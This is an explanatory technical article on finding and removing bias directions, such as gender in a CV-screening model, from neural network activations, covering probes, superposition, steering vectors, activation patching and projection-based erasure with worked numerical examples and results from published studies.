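# Whether a bias can be separated from useful knowledge in a model's activations

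## Bias, task knowledge and directions in a model's activations

A machine-learning model has a bias when its answers depend on a property of the input that should not affect them. Developers can try to correct this by retraining the model on better data, or by finding where the property appears in the model's activations (the numbers it computes) and removing it. Many methods of the second kind assume that the property lies along a single direction in the space of activations, and that deleting this direction preserves the rest of what the model has learned. However, there may be no such direction, or the direction may also carry information that the model needs.

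An *attribute*, written Z, is a property of the input that should not affect the answer in the case at hand, such as the gender a name suggests, the background of a photograph or the length of an essay. A *bias* is a model's undue reliance on an attribute. A model can recognise an attribute without being biased, just as a recruiter can notice that an applicant's name is Mary and still judge the application on its merits. The *task label*, W, is what the model is supposed to predict or judge, and its *task knowledge* is the information in its internal numbers that it needs to do this.

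The attribute behind a bias may be irrelevant to the task or partly relevant to it. If nearly every training photograph of a camel shows desert, an image classifier may learn to predict "camel" from sand, which works well in training but fails on a camel in a meadow. The background has no bearing on the correct label, so a perfect classifier could ignore it. A language model may absorb a social stereotype, such as an association between nursing and women, but it cannot ignore gender altogether, because it has to represent that a queen is a woman. Bias is harder still to separate in models that developers use to score other models' answers. Such a model may favour a surface feature like length, but some answers are longer because they are more complete, so part of the preference may be correct, and length alone is not enough to identify which part.

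### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called an *activation*. A language model computes one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*, instead of replacing what came before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this total as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. These components are attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at each token. The arithmetic of the residual stream doesn't single out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction,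 and there is no particular reason to expect it to line up with a single coordinate.

A small example shows what that means. Suppose a layer has three dimensions instead of several thousand, and some input has the activation h = (3, 1, 2). A direction is a vector of length 1, say u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the two is

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6.

This number is the activation's component along u. Another input, with activation (1, −2, 2), has the component 0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −1.0. If CVs with female names mostly score above zero and CVs with male names mostly score below, anyone who knows u can usually tell from the activation which gender the name suggests. Subtracting 2.6 × u from h gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose component along u is zero. This operation, called *projection*, is the basic tool for removing a direction.

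Researchers can find u automatically by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe learns a direction and a threshold. Researchers take high accuracy on new inputs as evidence that the activations contain information about the property.

A probe's accuracy can overstate the evidence that a model represents an attribute internally. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that other researchers had trained on the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and letter sequences, with no language model, did almost as well as the probes on every attribute. Chatbots had written the conversations to reflect each attribute, so the text itself already revealed it. The model may still represent these attributes internally,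 but the probes' accuracy does not establish that it does.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If an activation has a large component along the furriness direction, the model at that layer represents its input as strongly furry. The strong version covers every feature (roughly, every concept or property) that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

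The strong version, that all features are linear, looks false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a network trained on games of Othello. Linear probes told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead tested whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The claim that "gender is linear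 in language models" is therefore too vague to test, but an experiment could contradict a claim about first names at one layer of one model, on one set of CVs.

Directions for different features can also overlap. At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, and networks appear to use far more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks store the extra features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, which works as long as few features are active at once. This arrangement, called *superposition*, causes interference between features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, each 72° from the next. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the reading along the first direction is 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead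 of 1. Projecting out the first direction also weakens the other features. A neighbouring feature active alone at strength 1 then reads 0.90 along its own direction, and a feature 144° away reads 0.35. Overlaps can be far smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, but removing a direction still weakens any feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small artificial networks, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

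Because of superposition, a model's activations may also still contain an attribute that no linear probe can find. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze two rare features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become, while a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it.

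### Where the idea of a bias direction came from

The idea of a bias direction predates today's language models. It comes from work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The difference between two word vectors often captures a relation. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes, including the one in its title. The paper's main embedding had 300 dimensions and was learned from Google News articles.

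To find a direction for gender, they took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses. So they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One component accounted for far more of the variance than any other, and they took it as the gender direction g. But when Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated this kind of analysis in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, the leading component held only about 48% of the variance, and the first five together held nearly 80%.

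Bolukbasi and colleagues then removed the gender direction g from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but left it in words such as "queen". For each neutral word's vector w, they computed w − (w·g)g, where w·g is the dot product, and rescaled the result to length 1. They also made the two words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from every neutral word, so that "babysit" was no longer closer to one of them.

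The change appeared to separate bias cleanly from knowledge. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered one completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

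But the direction alone did not separate knowledge from stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition and for words that are male or female by stereotype. Checking whether a word lay closer to "she" or to "he" sorted the definitional words correctly 92% of the time and the stereotyped ones 89% of the time, so knowledge and stereotype lay along much the same direction. To keep "queen" female while making "nurse" neutral, the researchers used a list of gender-specific words. They chose 218 with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier expanded the list to 6,449. Such a list can work when every word has one fixed vector, but a language model computes a new activation for every word in every context, and nobody can list in advance all the contexts in which a word should carry gender.

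The evaluation also favored the method, because the procedure for generating analogies searched for word pairs whose difference was parallel to "she" minus "he", which is very nearly the direction the researchers had just removed. Kresin and colleagues found that stereotyped associations, measured more broadly, persist after the leading component is removed.

### Readable, relied on, removable

Discussions of bias directions often conflate three claims: that the attribute can be read from the activations, that the model's biased behaviour relies on it, and that it can be removed without harming task performance.

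Suppose a hiring model scores CVs and drafts replies to applicants. It has to read each applicant's name, at least to address the reply, but it should not weigh the gender that the name suggests. If a probe can predict gender from the model's activations with 95% accuracy, the activations contain information about gender. This is expected, because the model has processed names such as "Mary" that suggest a gender.

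To find out whether the score relies on gender, one has to swap "Mary" for "John" in otherwise identical CVs, or alter the activation's component along the gender direction, and see whether the score changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues described a similar case, in which a search engine chooses between two students' web pages that differ only in those names. Their embedding placed computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine using it would rank John's page above Mary's.

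Even if removing the direction changes the score, it may also do damage. The model may use the same direction to pick the right pronoun in a reference letter, or to understand a line about captaining the women's rowing team. If nursing experience overlaps with that direction, removing it makes a relevant qualification harder for the model to recognize. Removal may also do no harm because the model never used the direction, but in that case it hasn't reduced any bias either.

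Experiments show that a model does not always rely on information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the direction it found, and repeated this until no probe beat always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for the constant guess, but deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Fine-grained part of speech was about as readable, at 89.5%, but deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Across the six properties,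 probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the property's importance for word prediction.

Those numbers have caveats. Deleting information about phrase starts did slightly reduce BERT's performance, by about 0.8 points, when it had to predict hidden words, its original training task. The repeated projection was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases random deletions hurt the task more than this procedure's targeted ones, a problem that two newer removal methods did not have. And an unchanged output does not prove that the model ignores a property, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information elsewhere may sustain the behaviour.

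Studies of newer models have found similar results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into finer candidate features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that category relations could be read from all four models it tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions for these relations often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

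The example closest to bias comes from *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), which had the language model Mistral-7B predict how American demographic groups answer survey questions. Inside the model, the arrangement of the groups resembled their real differences of opinion, with correlations up to about 0.63. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt shifted the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error, even though the task called for using that identity. When Robbani swapped activations between groups, the effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, where the internal arrangement was among the least accurate. The swapping experiments cover only one model. They also alter one layer at a time, so redundant copies of the identity information in other layers could be hiding some of the model's reliance on it.

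Direct evidence that a property can be removed is harder to get, because it requires showing that nothing else was lost. To check this, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property, gave its correct value back to BERT as an extra input, and retrained the final step. For part of speech, word prediction recovered almost fully, to 92.7%. For the grammatical relations between words, which had required removing 738 directions, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had also destroyed other information that the model needed.

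## Estimating a bias direction and testing whether one exists

To estimate the hiring model's gender direction, a developer records activations at one layer, and at the same position in the text, for CVs with female names and CVs with male names. Ideally, the CVs come in pairs that differ only in the name. If more of the women's CVs than the men's mention nursing, the estimate reflects nursing as well as gender.

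### Four estimators

The simplest estimate is the *difference of means*,

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation for female names and μ₀ the average for male names. With matched pairs, d is also the average of the pair differences δᵢ, where δᵢ is the activation for CV i with a female name minus the activation for the same CV with a male name. Researchers often use d as a *steering vector*: they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. As Braun recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an early version of this method used a single pair of texts, "Love" and "Hate", and a later one averages over hundreds of pairs to get a cleaner estimate.

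A *logistic probe* estimates the probability p that an activation h comes from a CV with a female name:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training sets the weights w and the threshold b so that p is high for female names and low for male ones. It does this by minimising the average of −log p over the female names and −log(1 − p) over the male ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The estimated direction is w divided by its length.

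Bolukbasi and colleagues instead took the first principal component of their word pairs' differences. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, write this method as a matrix calculation. For n pairs, the matrix comes to

C = ¼ (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + δₙδₙᵀ),

and the first component is the unit vector u that makes (δ₁·u)² + … + (δₙ·u)² as large as possible. Squaring discards the sign, so u and −u fit equally well, and the developer has to decide which of them points towards "female".

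The developer can also start from the behaviour. They pick a loss L that is low when the model gives the desired output, and use gradient descent to search for the vector v that minimises the sum of L(f(hᵢ + v), yᵢ), where f stands for the remaining layers. In the hiring model, hᵢ could be the activation for a CV with a male name and yᵢ the score that the same CV gets with a female name. But a vector with thousands of coordinates can be adjusted in many ways. Braun cites early work in which vectors found this way made the language model GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. GPT-2 presumably has no built-in direction for each of those sentences, so a vector can control an output without corresponding to anything the model normally represents.

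### Why the estimates disagree

These methods can give very different vectors for the same data. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates. The group averages are 4 apart along the first coordinate, but each group has a standard deviation of 4, so the groups overlap heavily. The averages are only 1 apart along the second, but the standard deviation is 0.25, so the groups hardly overlap. The difference of means is (4, 1), which lies mostly along the first coordinate.

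A good classifier relies on the second coordinate. For bell-shaped groups with the same spread, the best linear classifier has weights w = Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. Statisticians call this *linear discriminant analysis*. In the example, this formula divides each coordinate of d by its variance, which gives w = (4/16, 1/0.0625) = (0.25, 16). The directions of w and d are 75° apart.

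The classifier's direction, w, predicts gender better than d does, but projecting it out removes less of the gender information. A threshold along w sorts 98% of the CVs correctly, compared with 70% along d. But projecting out w leaves the first coordinate almost unchanged, and a new probe can still classify 69% of the CVs correctly. Projecting out d makes the group averages equal, and a linear probe on what remains does no better than chance.

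In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain the same problem for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that place their boundary in the widest gap between two groups. Only the points at the edges of the groups determine where that gap lies, so two datasets with the same outline can give the same direction even if most of their points lie in different places. The difference of means uses every point, but a few extreme points can pull an average away from most of its group. They also propose a version of it based on a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes too long to compute in high dimensions.

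Variation among the pairs can change the result of principal component analysis. The average of the matrices δᵢδᵢᵀ equals ddᵀ plus the covariance of the differences around d, so the first component follows d only when the shift shared by all pairs outweighs the variation between them. Otherwise, it can point along whatever varies most between pairs, which may have little to do with gender.

### Do the individual differences agree?

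All four methods return a vector whether or not the model has a gender direction. Splitting 200 CVs at random into two groups of 100 still produces a difference of means about 14% as long as an activation's typical distance from the overall average. Probes can be even more misleading, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 200 activations perfectly, however they are labelled. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on new inputs.

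One way to test whether a bias direction exists is to look at the individual pairs. The two sets of pair differences below have the same mean. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Pair | Aligned set | Cosine with mean | Scattered set | Cosine with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 0.97 | (2, 6) | 0.32 |
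| 2 | (2, −0.5) | 0.97 | (2, −6) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0) | 1.00 | (6, 0) | 1.00 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0) | 1.00 | (−2, 0) | −1.00 |
| Average | (2, 0) | 0.99 | (2, 0) | 0.16 |

The average cosine measures directional agreement. In the aligned set, adding (2, 0) to the activation for a male name always gives a point within 0.5 of the activation for the matching female name. In the scattered set, the result is off by 4 or 6, and for the fourth pair the activation moves in the wrong direction. The first principal component of the scattered set is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the mean difference.

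The two groups can overlap even when all the pairs agree. If every name change shifts the activation by (2, 0), but the CVs are spread over a range of 40 along the same axis, agreement is perfect but the component along that axis barely helps to predict the name. Researchers measure separation with the *discriminability index* d′, which is the distance between the two groups' average components divided by the typical standard deviation within each group. With averages 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives d′ = 4, and a threshold halfway between the averages sorts 98% of cases correctly if both groups are bell-shaped. A standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, and the same threshold sorts 69% correctly.

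Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether these two measures predict how well steering works, and Braun's thesis extends the analysis. They used the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions, each covering one behaviour, such as preferring a small immediate reward, holding liberal political views or being willing to manipulate people. For each behaviour, they recorded the activations at layer 13 for 250 questions, first with the matching answer appended and then with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the difference between the means of these two sets of activations. They added the vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured how much it raised the logit (the model's raw score) of the matching answer relative to the opposite one.

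Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it moved the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% from one dataset to another, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour might produce 50%. Across datasets, higher directional agreement and higher d′ each predicted larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. The rank correlations were all statistically significant.

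The thesis also reports enough to estimate how strong the agreement was. The typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The steering vector is the average of the differences, and it gets shorter when they point in different directions and partly cancel. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector equals its length divided by theirs. These ratios then correspond to an agreement of roughly 0.5 for the easiest datasets and below 0.25 for the hardest. An agreement of 0.5 means that a typical pair difference is 60° away from the steering vector. This is far more agreement than chance would give, since 250 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with their own mean. But even for the most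 steerable behaviours, the differences agreed much less than those in the aligned set in the table.

The lengths of the pair differences varied by a similar relative amount in easy and hard datasets. This suggests that steering was unreliable because the differences pointed in different directions, not because their lengths varied. Behaviours with high directional agreement also needed fewer examples before the estimate stabilised. For most datasets, a vector estimated from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one estimated from 500.

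How well the two groups separate also depends on how the direction is estimated. Braun repeated the analysis with directions from a logistic probe and from linear discriminant analysis. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped heavily along the difference of means but hardly at all along the classifiers' directions. However, Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate that many points under almost any labelling, so the small overlap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it appears. Separation along the discriminant direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the difference of means.

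High agreement among the pair differences can also be an artefact of the prompts. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of producing the pairs, some of which put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question. The instructions made the differences much more consistent. The dataset that ranked 34th of 36 for steerability went from 0.19 to 0.99 on a score for how quickly the vector settles. Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. A likely explanation is that when every positive example contains much the same instruction, the differences are similar because they all reflect that text, however the model represents the behaviour. Similarly, if every CV with a female name also had "Ms" at the top, the differences could be very consistent because they all reflect that title.

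These experiments are limited evidence about bias. They used one older model and mostly tested opinions and dispositions, and they added a vector, which is a different operation from removing a direction. Braun also acknowledges that the link between geometry and steering is only a correlation. Still, a developer can compute both measures before changing the model, and low agreement is a good reason to doubt that a single vector represents the attribute.

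### Is one direction enough?

A linearly encoded attribute may still need more than one direction. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) formulates the assumption behind many debiasing methods more generally, as the hypothesis that some linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) fully contains the information about gender bias. We need to check both how many dimensions the subspace has and whether a linear subspace is adequate.

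Lee and colleagues' example of the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle, shows why the number of directions matters. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and differ only in the second, which is 0.78 for one and −0.78 for the other. Reading or deleting a single direction in this plane therefore misses part of the information. Social attributes with more than two categories raise a similar problem even without a circle. The averages of three groups usually form a triangle, so making them equal requires removing two directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues use n − 1 projections for n groups for this reason.

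The iterated procedure that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT removes one probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe succeeds. For a binary attribute, the number of rounds is a misleading measure of how many dimensions the attribute occupies. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the procedure, notes that removing one classifier's direction isn't enough because several directions can each partly capture the attribute. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe still worked after the first removal, although projecting out the difference of means would have been sufficient. To remove gender from GloVe word embeddings, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one projection along the difference of means, while the iterated procedure needed 10 to 15. The larger number reflects the choice of direction and doesn't show that gender occupies 10 to 15 dimensions.

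Success with one projection also proves little, because projecting out the difference of means makes the two averages equal on the data used to compute them, whatever the activations look like. Both the scattered set and the aligned set in the table would pass this test.

It is more informative to compare the pair differences with chance. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) did this for word embeddings and concluded that there is roughly one important gender direction, beyond which the subspace does not differ significantly from a random one. This is consistent with the result from Kresin and colleagues, whose leading component explained less than half of the variance. Much of the rest may be noise from the particular words, since "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ in how people use them as well as in gender.

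Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a linear subspace is adequate for capturing gender bias. They used kernel principal component analysis, which maps each word vector into a larger space that contains nonlinear combinations of its coordinates. A vector (x, y), for example, might gain the coordinates x², xy and y². They then looked for the gender component among the pair differences in the larger space and removed it there. A flat subspace in the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one, so if gender bias were curved, this procedure should remove more of it than the ordinary linear method does.

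Vargas and Cotterell found that nonlinear removal worked about as well as linear removal. One measure was an association test that compares how close career and family words lie to male and female names. In the Google News embedding, the effect size was 1.62 originally, 1.33 after linear removal, and between 1.31 and 1.32 after removal with three nonlinear kernels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% after linear removal, and to between 71.5% and 72.0% after nonlinear removal. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity hardly changed under either method. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings, but said some other nonlinear technique might still do better.

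The numbers support a narrower conclusion. The linear method left plenty of gender information behind, since a classifier could still sort 70% of words correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the association between gender and careers also remained. Neither the linear method nor its nonlinear versions removed this remainder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) makes a related objection that other researchers had already questioned whether the linear method works, so an extension of it is a weak basis for testing nonlinearity. The result also concerns fixed word vectors, not the activations of a language model.

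### Does changing the component change the behaviour?

A direction could pass all of these tests without affecting the hiring model's scores. To connect it to the bias, the developer has to change the activations' components along it and check whether the score gap between CVs that differ only in the name shrinks. If, for example, the gap falls from 6 points to 1, while an equally large change along a random direction leaves it at 6, that is evidence that the biased scores rely on the estimated direction. A change in the scores alone would not be evidence of this, because almost any large enough disturbance changes them.

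For this reason, amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues' method for BERT, uses two controls: removing random directions instead of the property, and giving the model back the property's correct value after removal. If random removal does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property. Broad part-of-speech categories such as noun and verb passed both controls. Removing them deleted 264 directions and cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions left it at 89.7%. Giving the model back the correct categories raised accuracy to 97.3%, about what an unmodified BERT reaches when it is also given them.

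The evidence for grammatical relations was less clear, although Elazar and colleagues list them among the properties that matter for word prediction. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left accuracy at 7.1%. Removing as many random directions left it at 12.3%, so most of the damage came from deleting nearly all the dimensions. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%. By the method's own rule, this result doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations. More precise removal helps with this problem. For all three properties tested in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the newer methods let the model recover better once it was given the correct values again.

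Another common intervention is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on one input, store an activation, and insert it while the model processes a different input. To test a single direction v, they replace only the component along it. Inserting Mary's component into John's activation gives

h(John) + ((h(Mary) − h(John))·v) v.

The score may move towards Mary's even if the model does not normally use v to produce its bias, because the intervention can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion.

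For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for female names and −1 for male names, but has no effect on the score. The later layers add the second coordinate to the score, but it is 0 for every ordinary CV. This model has no gender bias, since h(Mary) = (1, 0) and h(John) = (−1, 0) get the same score. Now take v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two coordinate axes. The component along v separates female from male names perfectly. Patching Mary's component into John's activation adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1), which raises John's score by 1. The patch creates a gender effect by activating a coordinate that gender never influences. Projecting v out of John's activation also changes the second coordinate, producing (−0.5, 0.5) and raising his score by 0.5.

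Patching the two coordinates separately removes the false result. Patching the first has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching the second has no effect because its value is the same for Mary and John. A researcher can therefore test a candidate direction by splitting it into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then checking whether the part they use differs between the groups on ordinary inputs. Patching a subspace with more than one dimension can produce the same illusion.

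### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even a causal effect does not identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a short argument for this. When v is small, adding it to an activation changes the model's outputs by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each coordinate of the activation. If there is a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The hiring model is an extreme case because its output is a single score. For any one CV, a small change to the activation affects the score only through its component along one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction leave the score as it was.

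However, J depends on the input, so a vector that leaves one CV's score unchanged may change another's. Two steering vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on the model's output for any input, and the proof assumes without showing that such directions exist.

The experiments do not fill this gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, towards five traits such as formality and politeness, and scored the resulting text with separate classifiers. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, but it clearly changed the model's raw outputs, or logits. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and an added perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For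 truthfulness, the added vector moved them further than the steering vector had.

They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component for each trait. The two vectors were far from parallel, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and still gave similar scores. This could mean that many different vectors produce the same sentiment, or that neither vector affected sentiment much. The paper does not tabulate how far each one moved the scores from their unsteered values.

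Braun and colleagues offer better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar effects. They used seven prompt types to make seven steering vectors for each behaviour, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. But the vectors' effects on individual questions were much less closely related, and for some prompt types the correlation was negative, so the vectors were not interchangeable.

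Conversely, one vector can have several possible meanings. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that when a space holds more concept directions than it has dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce exactly the same difference vector. For example, three concept directions in a plane, each 120° from the next, add up to zero, so strengthening the first concept by 1 produces the same vector as weakening both of the others by 1. A developer who sees only the difference vector can't tell which happened. The paper also argues that nudging the vector sideways can help steering in one case and hinder it in the other, so the difference vector alone doesn't determine the outcome.

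The choice between equivalent vectors may not matter to someone who only wants to steer a model, but it matters a great deal for removal. Suppose the score equals the first coordinate of the activation and ignores the second. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the score by exactly 1, so no steering experiment on the score can distinguish them. But projecting them out of an activation gives different results. For the activation (2, 6), which has a score of 2, removing the direction of (1, 0) gives (0, 6) and a score of 0. Removing the direction of (1, 1) instead gives (−2, 2) and a score of −2, because the score after removal depends on the second coordinate, which had no influence on it before.

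## Removing a direction from the activations

Once a developer has chosen a gender direction for the hiring model, they can use it in several ways. Below, h is an activation, r is a unit vector along the estimated direction, and d = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the average activations for female and male names.

### Adding, zeroing and resetting

Steering adds the same vector v to every activation:

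h′ = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried this on LLaMA-2 with the text "Long live the", for which the model's likeliest next word is "king". They added growing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the final activation. At α = 0.2 the likeliest word was "queen", and at 0.3 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The same vector did not change the model's preference between "king" and "King", so it moved gender without moving capitalisation.

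Adding the same vector to every activation removes no information about gender. If the activations for Mary and John both shift by αv, the difference between them stays the same, and a linear probe can tell them apart just as well. A steering vector can reduce the bias only if the later layers respond less to gender in the shifted activations. The developer can instead shift only one group. In its fairness experiments, *Representation Surgery* (2024) used a classifier that predicts gender with 96.8% accuracy, and moved only the activations the classifier labelled male towards the female ones. This can bring the two groups' averages together, but the developer then has to run a gender classifier on every applicant.

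The strength α also has no standard unit. Some methods rescale the vector before adding it and others keep its original length, so the same α can produce shifts of very different sizes (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*).

Projection avoids this problem because it uses only the direction:

h′ = h − (r·h) r.

This sets every component along r to zero, but it makes the group averages equal only if r points along d.

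Zero can be a bad value to choose, though. Suppose the components along r average 14 for female names and 10 for male names. Projection moves every activation by roughly 10 to 14 units to erase a difference of 4, and the later layers receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. *Affine editing* sets the component to a more typical value c instead:

h′ = h − (r·h − c) r.

With c = 12, the midpoint between the groups, the typical activation moves by about 2. A linear classifier would perform equally well if trained on the result of either edit, because the two edits differ only by the constant vector cr, which its threshold can offset. The choice can matter in a language model, because the later layers are not linear and nobody retrains them after the edit.

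Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used affine editing to neutralise race and gender at every token and layer in four open models that screened CVs. In early tests, setting the component along each direction to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers, possibly because their activations are exceptionally large. Affine editing, which sets the component to a midpoint instead, kept the Gemma-3 models working. Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, while Mistral's fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

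Karvonen and Marks also divided each coordinate of d by its standard deviation before using it as a direction. This reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but the edit no longer makes the group averages equal. In the earlier two-coordinate example, d was (4, 1) and the standard deviations were 4 and 0.25. The rescaled vector points along (1, 4), and projecting it out leaves a difference of (3.5, −0.9) between the averages. Such an edit may still reduce the bias in a model's decisions, but a new linear probe could find gender in the activations.

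### Repeated projection

*Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, is the repeated probing and projecting that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. Each new probe's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, since nothing is left along those, so k rounds with the directions r₁ to r_k amount to

h′ = h − (r₁·h) r₁ − … − (r_k·h) r_k.

*Null It Out* ran 35 rounds on GloVe word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, although a small neural network still reached 85%.

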